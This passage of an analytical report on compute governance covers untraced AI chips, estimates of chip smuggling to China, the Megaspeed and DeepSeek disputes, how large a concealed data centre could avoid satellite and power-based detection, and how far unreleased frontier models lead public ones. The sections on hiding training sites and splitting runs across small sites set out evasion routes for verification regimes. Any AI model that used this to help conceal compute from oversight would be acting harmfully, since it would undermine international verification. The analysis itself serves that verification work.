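*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates how many AI chips are unaccounted for, using Epoch AI's data from 2022 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to everyone else.

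Koopmanschap and Barten present these figures as chip counts, but they are in H100-equivalents, as a check on the Chinese share shows. ChinaTalk lists about 3.2 million Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers acquired legally. Many are weaker than an H100, so together they amount to only 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's 1.12 million.

### Why most of the remainder is not hidden

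Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Together with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and Elon Musk's xAI, they owned almost exactly 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 3.36 million therefore covers every smaller owner outside China, most of whom have nothing to hide.

Epoch AI suggests that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own more than half of the Nvidia chips in this group. Projects to give countries their own AI capacity made up 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, though many of these projects belong to the same cloud companies. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts a chip as sold when the chipmaker delivers it, which can be months before anyone switches it on, so the group also includes chips that are still with the firms that assemble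 them into servers. Nobody has traced the remainder, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of it, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so modest errors in either can change it a lot. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category. The mistake had inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten think are unaccounted for in total.

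The remainder is not a strict upper limit either, because Epoch AI assumes that chips sold to the biggest customers stayed with them. Its data also leave out China's smaller chipmakers, whose output ChinaTalk puts at roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. The total of 1.12 million H100-equivalents that went to Chinese customers doesn't show which customers have them or where they are.

These totals are also nearly a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents, so at that rate 2026 would add nearly 30 million more. A 5 per cent error in the total would then be about 2.5 million H100-equivalents instead of one million.

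### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved some there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on the market for them inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

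To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100-equivalents. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, through a front company. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appeared to be missing about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

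Epoch AI then discounted these figures, because allegations can be false and diverted chips may never reach China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China, although other passages suggest that most did. Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for Supermicro, and allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China. It also discounted the figures for unreliable reporting, using 80 per cent accuracy as its central value.

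Epoch AI's last step was to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted compute has been detected, with a median of about 25 per cent, though a footnote in the same report gives the range as 10 to 60 per cent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It expected a higher detection rate than for some other illegal trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. The diversion-side estimate had a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

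Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 the next month. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each usually selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for much larger sales from April to July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It then scaled the result up because some buyers import chips without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

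Both sides of the estimate use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the total and repeats this many times. Epoch AI averaged the two results, giving more weight to diversion. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of world compute and roughly a third of the compute inside China. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

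The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either side's own interval, because unusually low results on both sides rarely coincide and averaging therefore narrows the range. The true uncertainty is probably wider, since this much narrowing is justified only if the two sides' errors are independent. Several cases appear on both lists, and both lists depend on journalists or prosecutors having found something.

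### How much depends on the detection rate

The detection rate plays the same role here as the detection probability *d* did for a hidden data centre. Epoch AI's median figures imply that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents of reported diversion remain after the discounts. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the total.

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
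|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

These totals cover most of the estimated range for diverted chips, so uncertainty about the detection rate matters more than uncertainty about any one case. Two officials who accept the same indictments can still reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight if one thinks smugglers are rarely caught and the other thinks they usually are.

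The reported cases alone are not enough to determine the rate. One way to estimate it is to check how often two independent investigations find the same chips, since a large overlap would suggest that few remain undiscovered. But Epoch AI could not tell how many of the smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* described in July 2025 were also in the Supermicro indictment.

### Other estimates and checks

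The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives a central estimate of about 140,000, with a 90 per cent interval from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used this estimate for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

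| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | None | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

CNAS and ChinaTalk have different figures for 2024 because ChinaTalk treated all the chips as H100s or better, while CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips.

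The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI also borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro case.

Trade records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

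Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters lied to Malaysian customs and importers told Chinese customs the truth, which they could do because China does not ban the chips. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, China may count a server as Malaysian because it was made there, even if Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore. The gap makes large-scale smuggling more credible, but it covers only one route, so it does not show whether the total is nearer 300,000 or a million.

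Malaysia has intercepted at least one shipment of the suspected kind. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the sender had declared the servers as electric components and planned to send them on to another Asian country. The servers were worth about 0.4 per cent of the gap in the trade records. C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

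Electricity supply offers a way to test individual cases. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is unlikely that one little-known firm was running them all there.

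Smuggling on this scale weakens the argument that chip supply limits a secret Chinese programme. By March 2026, Huawei had sold Ascend 910C chips amounting to about 690,000 H100-equivalents. That was too few to match Colossus 2, but adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips would take the total past it. However, a government would have to collect nearly all of these chips from their current owners, and ChinaTalk doubts how well smuggled chips would work in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. A secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents is much more plausible, since it would need only about 15 per cent of the smuggled total.

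### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

Claims about one company's chips can be as uncertain as the national totals. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model in 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). It used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost about $5.6 million.

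DeepSeek had stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, and the rent was notional and did not reflect what the company had spent on hardware. Many people nevertheless took the figure as the cost of building the model from scratch. DeepSeek could have used the same number of GPU-hours whether it owned 2,048 chips, the number it reported using, or 50,000.

Outsiders could partly check the GPU-hours. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each word fragment it processes, which anyone can confirm because the model is open-weight, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion fragments. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per fragment, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. At the claimed GPU-hours, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. That is a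 normal rate for a large training run, so the claim is plausible, although the number of fragments is DeepSeek's own unverified figure.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, and that it could not talk about them because of export controls. He did not explain how he knew. About a week later the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the same figure, but for all Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. It thought that about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and that DeepSeek had ordered many H20s. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, so if the other 30,000 were all H20s, the total would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. That is about half of Wang's figure, and DeepSeek could have bought most of the chips legally. SemiAnalysis relied on its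 own industry research, which outsiders could not check in full.

Reuters reported in June 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the export ban, but far fewer than 50,000. A senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. These accounts can all be true, because a company may own chips it did not use for a particular model.

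The latest claim came in February 2026, when a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell these chips to China at full strength. The official would not say how the government knew. The technology news site The Information had published a similar report two months earlier, citing unnamed people, and Nvidia had called such smuggling far-fetched. Both reports could come from the same source. The Supermicro case suggests that Blackwells were reaching China in 2025, which makes the claim more plausible, but it does not connect any of them to DeepSeek.

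In September 2025, in material accompanying an article in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged owning A100s and using them for early experiments. This fits a *Financial Times* report, cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the ban. Those A100s would add only about 3,000 H100-equivalents. Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s has the least support. SemiAnalysis and Reuters' sources both contradict it, though both support the suspicion that DeepSeek had some banned chips.

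### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, unlike DeepSeek, has had its chips counted. The company rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of them, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request and found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

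Some of the missing chips could have been in storage. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the largest stock of missing chips in the public record was mostly in warehouses.

There are reasons to want someone other than Nvidia to check its count, though none of them shows that the count was wrong. Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling. On 8 November 2026 it opened an investigation into Huang, who had admitted to a relationship with a senior Megaspeed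 executive.

American officials gave their own account in mid-November. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) says the affair exposed divisions within the Trump administration. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that officials checked Megaspeed in person that month with the Singaporean police.

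Even so, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. Nvidia may still have stopped its own sales, with its chips reaching Megaspeed through other sellers. Megaspeed also bought from a server maker called Aivres, according to reports that Epoch AI cites.

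Megaspeed accounts for about 39 per cent of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. If none of its chips went to China, the reported total would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. In a newer allegation, two people who know the Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all the cases in the database put together. It's unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's. If the allegation is true, the amount of known smuggling would rise, but the estimate of total smuggling would rise by a smaller proportion, because a larger share of smuggling would have come to light.

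### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres outside China, as Megaspeed does, is generally legal. Grunewald explains that American rules allow it as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Epoch AI therefore leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate. In its ownership data, it lists them under the cloud company, so many are among the 15.7 million chips it has traced.

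ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. It added up the likely sizes of known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

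Smuggled chips make up a smaller share of China's compute when rented chips are counted. They are about a third of the total in Epoch AI's account but about a sixth in ChinaTalk's, which includes rented chips and comes to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second analyst at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, but the second warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

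The rented amount could be far larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies know who their customers are, but when ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers how much of their compute serves companies based in China, none would say.

For a government worried about hidden capability, rented chips are less alarming than smuggled ones in one respect, because they are in buildings with known owners who can cut a customer off. But the customer can keep any models it has already trained. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, according to Fortune (2025). ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. These engineers avoided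 the delay by carrying the data, and planned to bring the finished models home.

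## How large a data centre could escape notice

Training a large model on smuggled chips requires a building with power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders couldn't tell such a building from its neighbours if it held up to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if the owner wasn't trying to hide it. A site of that size could have trained GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, in about six months.

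### What gives a data centre away

The clearest sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and removing that heat takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice in a satellite photograph.

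The equipment looks more ordinary as the site shrinks.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Similar-looking places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

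About 3 per cent of American commercial buildings have central chillers. If the share were the same in a country with five million commercial buildings, analysts looking for a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents by its chillers would have 150,000 candidates. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive sign.

Electricity use also becomes a weaker clue as data centres get smaller. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A 0.1-megawatt site is one of millions of mid-sized electricity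 customers. Investigators would also need the electricity company's records, which a rival state is unlikely to hand over, and an owner can bypass the company by generating its own power.

Satellites can photograph heat directly. In December 2025 the thermal-imaging company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which it says shows the activity inside. The site mines bitcoin, and its heat looks the same as heat from AI chips, so such images are better at showing that a known site is running than at showing what it does. Noise and vibration sensors have to be near the building, so they too are mainly useful for confirming a suspicion.

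All these methods detect power use, and how much compute a megawatt can run depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates that one of Meta's sites has 151,000 H100-equivalents on 133 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 0.9 kilowatts each. Huawei's Horinger campus, on the estimates given earlier, needs about 2.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A secret site using Huawei chips would therefore need about three times as much power as a site with the same compute but chips as efficient as Meta's. This gives anyone building in secret another reason to want smuggled Nvidia chips.

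### Recognising a site and finding it

The 10-megawatt limit relies heavily on Joshua Clymer's test of a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Four sites are very few, and none was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in ten would have had a 12 per cent chance of recognising them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

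A program of this kind can only assess buildings that someone selects for it. Epoch AI usually starts its search for a site from a news report, a permit or a rumour. For example, its researchers had little reason to look in Madison County, Mississippi, until they read that Amazon had data centres there. Epoch AI says they then looked through satellite images of the county and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

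The detection probability *d* is therefore the chance of looking in the right place multiplied by the chance of recognising what is there. If analysts look at a tenth of the places where a site could be, and recognise nine in ten of the data centres they see, *d* is only 0.09. They could instead run the program on every building in the country, but if it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of five million commercial buildings, investigators would have 50,000 sites to rule out.

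Researchers who use public sources may start missing sites well above 10 megawatts. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI was describing the United States, where builders publish permits and few owners have much to hide.

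### Sites whose owners try to hide them

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. One of their arguments is that the owner would need enough untraced chips. But they think about a million are unaccounted for, which rules out a secret site of several million H100-equivalents but not one of 100,000. Their better argument is that larger sites employ more people and leave more records, any of which could expose them. They list concealment among the subjects that need more research.

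Rahman (2026) states more confidently, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and space to hide. Rahman's evidence is Epoch AI's work on large data centres. Those are mostly commercial sites whose owners had little reason to hide them, so their visibility shows little about how well a determined state could hide one.

Maintenance also makes a large site harder to hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate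 per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Technicians have to fix some of these faults by hand, so a site this large needs staff and spare parts wherever it is. Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised site on land.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues give satellite images and inspections of suspect sites only a supplementary role, because a determined state could get round them. They still see some value in forcing a state to hide a site, because hiding it costs more and involves more people, any of whom might talk. Published credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

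Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide sites of 5,000 chips. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is within the range of sizes that Clymer's sample left untested. Another reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips is that most data centres contain no AI chips and some run classified government networks. Inspectors who went from building to building would spend most of their time in ones without AI chips, and would often have to ask to enter places that no government wants to open.

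Tracking chips from the factory works much less well for chips that have already left, including those smuggled to China. Investigators still need a way to find the buildings that house these chips, and Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data-centre construction as well.

### What a hidden site could train

How much a hidden site matters depends on what its owner could do with it. The time that a training run takes is

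operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the developer achieves in practice. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to the figures that Teague and colleagues use. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them do about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a California law regulates developers, would therefore take about 25 million seconds, or nearly ten months. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days.

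For comparison, Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives a much rougher estimate of about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud.

| Training run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
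|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵) | 5 years | 6 months | 19 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10²⁷ operations | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Calculating at 8-bit precision would roughly halve these times. But the times don't include the experiments that come before a final run, which the owner of a hidden site would also have to do somewhere.

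Nobody would choose to train for four years, because starting later would give a better result. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer could wait a year, do the equivalent of a four-year run in 16 months, and finish 20 months sooner. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* uses such trends to estimate how long a run can sensibly last.

The sizes that Koopmanschap and Barten leave open therefore differ greatly in what they would allow an owner to train. An owner with a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reproduce a leading model of 2025 but could not keep up with the largest training runs since. With 100,000, the owner could match those runs in less than a year.

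### Why smaller sites will matter more

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, and better chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. Together, these trends cut the power needed to train a model of fixed ability almost fivefold a year. If the training time stays the same, a model that needs a 100-megawatt site for training today would need a 10-megawatt site in about a year and a half.

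The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take eight years on 1,000 H100-equivalents today. Two years from now, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 11 months at the lower rate and in less than a day at the higher one. Scher and Thiergart add that AI systems may speed up algorithmic research, because much of it is ordinary engineering that AI could take over fairly early.

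Distributed training, which splits one run between several sites, also makes small sites more useful. Scher and Thiergart think that a state determined to break an agreement would readily pay 30 per cent more to use 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each instead of one site with 100,000.

Rahman simulated a much more extreme version, with at most 16 H100-equivalents at each site, ordinary internet connections between them and up to two years for training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 4,706 sites, with about 75,000 H100s and $3.8 billion of hardware. The model would be only about as good as one from an efficient conventional run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated size of GPT-4's. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a small model on far more data than it can use well. Rahman finds that larger sites waste much less computation, which would help a state able to hide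 5,000 chips at a time.

Real projects of this kind are still small by frontier standards, but they are growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites decentralised training of models with up to 10 billion parameters. Rahman checked the simulation against a more recent model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if this trend continues, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs physically.

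Spreading a training run over many sites gives searchers more chances to find one. If *d*, the chance of finding a given site, is 0.1 for each of 20 sites and the searches are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 88 per cent. But the sites would probably resemble one another, so a method that missed one would tend to miss the rest. Finding one site would also reveal only 5,000 chips, a number that many companies own for ordinary reasons. Rahman notes that investigators who find one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run.

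### Whether the frontier will stay visible

Frontier training runs have needed more and more power, even as the power needed to reach any fixed level of ability has fallen. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold a year and runs stay the same length, the power needed for a frontier run roughly triples each year. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres, it calculated that the biggest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s if the trend continued.

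The owner of a hidden site would therefore fall further behind the leaders even while training better models each year. Scher and Thiergart call this a "performance effect", in which better algorithms help everyone, so the developers with the most compute tend to keep the best models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-scale runs the largest site could complete in a month, and expected the figure for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to exceed 225 by the end of 2027. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete about one every two months, and a site with 100,000 about five a month.

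But training compute for frontier models has not grown smoothly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute by putting more effort into improving it after its initial training. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again. The performance effect also assumes that good algorithms spread. A developer that found a much better algorithm and kept it secret could match the leaders with a smaller data centre.

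Whether a government should worry about small hidden sites depends on what it fears. If it fears that a rival will overtake it, the growth of frontier training runs helps, because the rival would probably need a site too large to hide easily. If it fears a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous microbe, it can rely on satellites only while training a model with that ability still takes a large site. Even then, satellites would reveal only the training, because, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

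## What outsiders can learn about models that are never released

Even with a complete map of the world's data centres, outsiders would still have to guess about the models inside them. A developer can use a new model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 leaves little doubt that the leading American developers have had stronger models than the ones they sold. The size of the gap is much less certain, because most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves.

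### The record from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs, so mathematicians could check them, but they had to take the company's word that the model had worked under contest conditions. A few weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5 but not the mathematics model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cited this as part of a trend of companies keeping their most capable systems in-house.

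The next case was a general model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model, says that staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Those partners and some outside testers, including government bodies, could judge the model for themselves. Everyone else had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account, though a software maintainer who receives a report of a flaw can confirm that it is real.

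On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report that described an unreleased "Model 2". The details given here all come from the company. Staff used the model heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic said it was noticeably better than Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest announced model, at many internal tasks, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

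In the autumn, outsiders gained evidence they could check. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had remained unproved for more than 150 years.

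Later that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed people who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The sources may have been repeating one another, so their accounts do not count as two dozen independent confirmations. Some insiders also wanted the companies to stop training new models, which gave them a reason to stress how powerful the models were. In the replies Mills quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said the company might hold models back even at a cost. Neither spokesperson disputed the gap between unreleased and public models or said how large it was.

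### How large the gap is

The simplest measure is the delay before public release. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic said it would release models with Mythos-level cyber abilities to all customers in the coming weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). By then its staff had been using Mythos Preview for three months. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public 13 days after giving it to selected partners, although its own staff presumably had it earlier.

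Test scores are also available for Model 2, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes two. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 per cent on the same test, so even the order of the models depends on what the test measures. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic had not bothered to give it a full set of general skills.

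A lead of one to several months is therefore a fair estimate for the middle of 2026. The evidence from mathematics suggests the lead may have grown since then, at least in that subject. But Mills's sources gave no figure, and "far more powerful" could mean anything from one good upgrade to several.

### Why an ability is easier to prove than its absence

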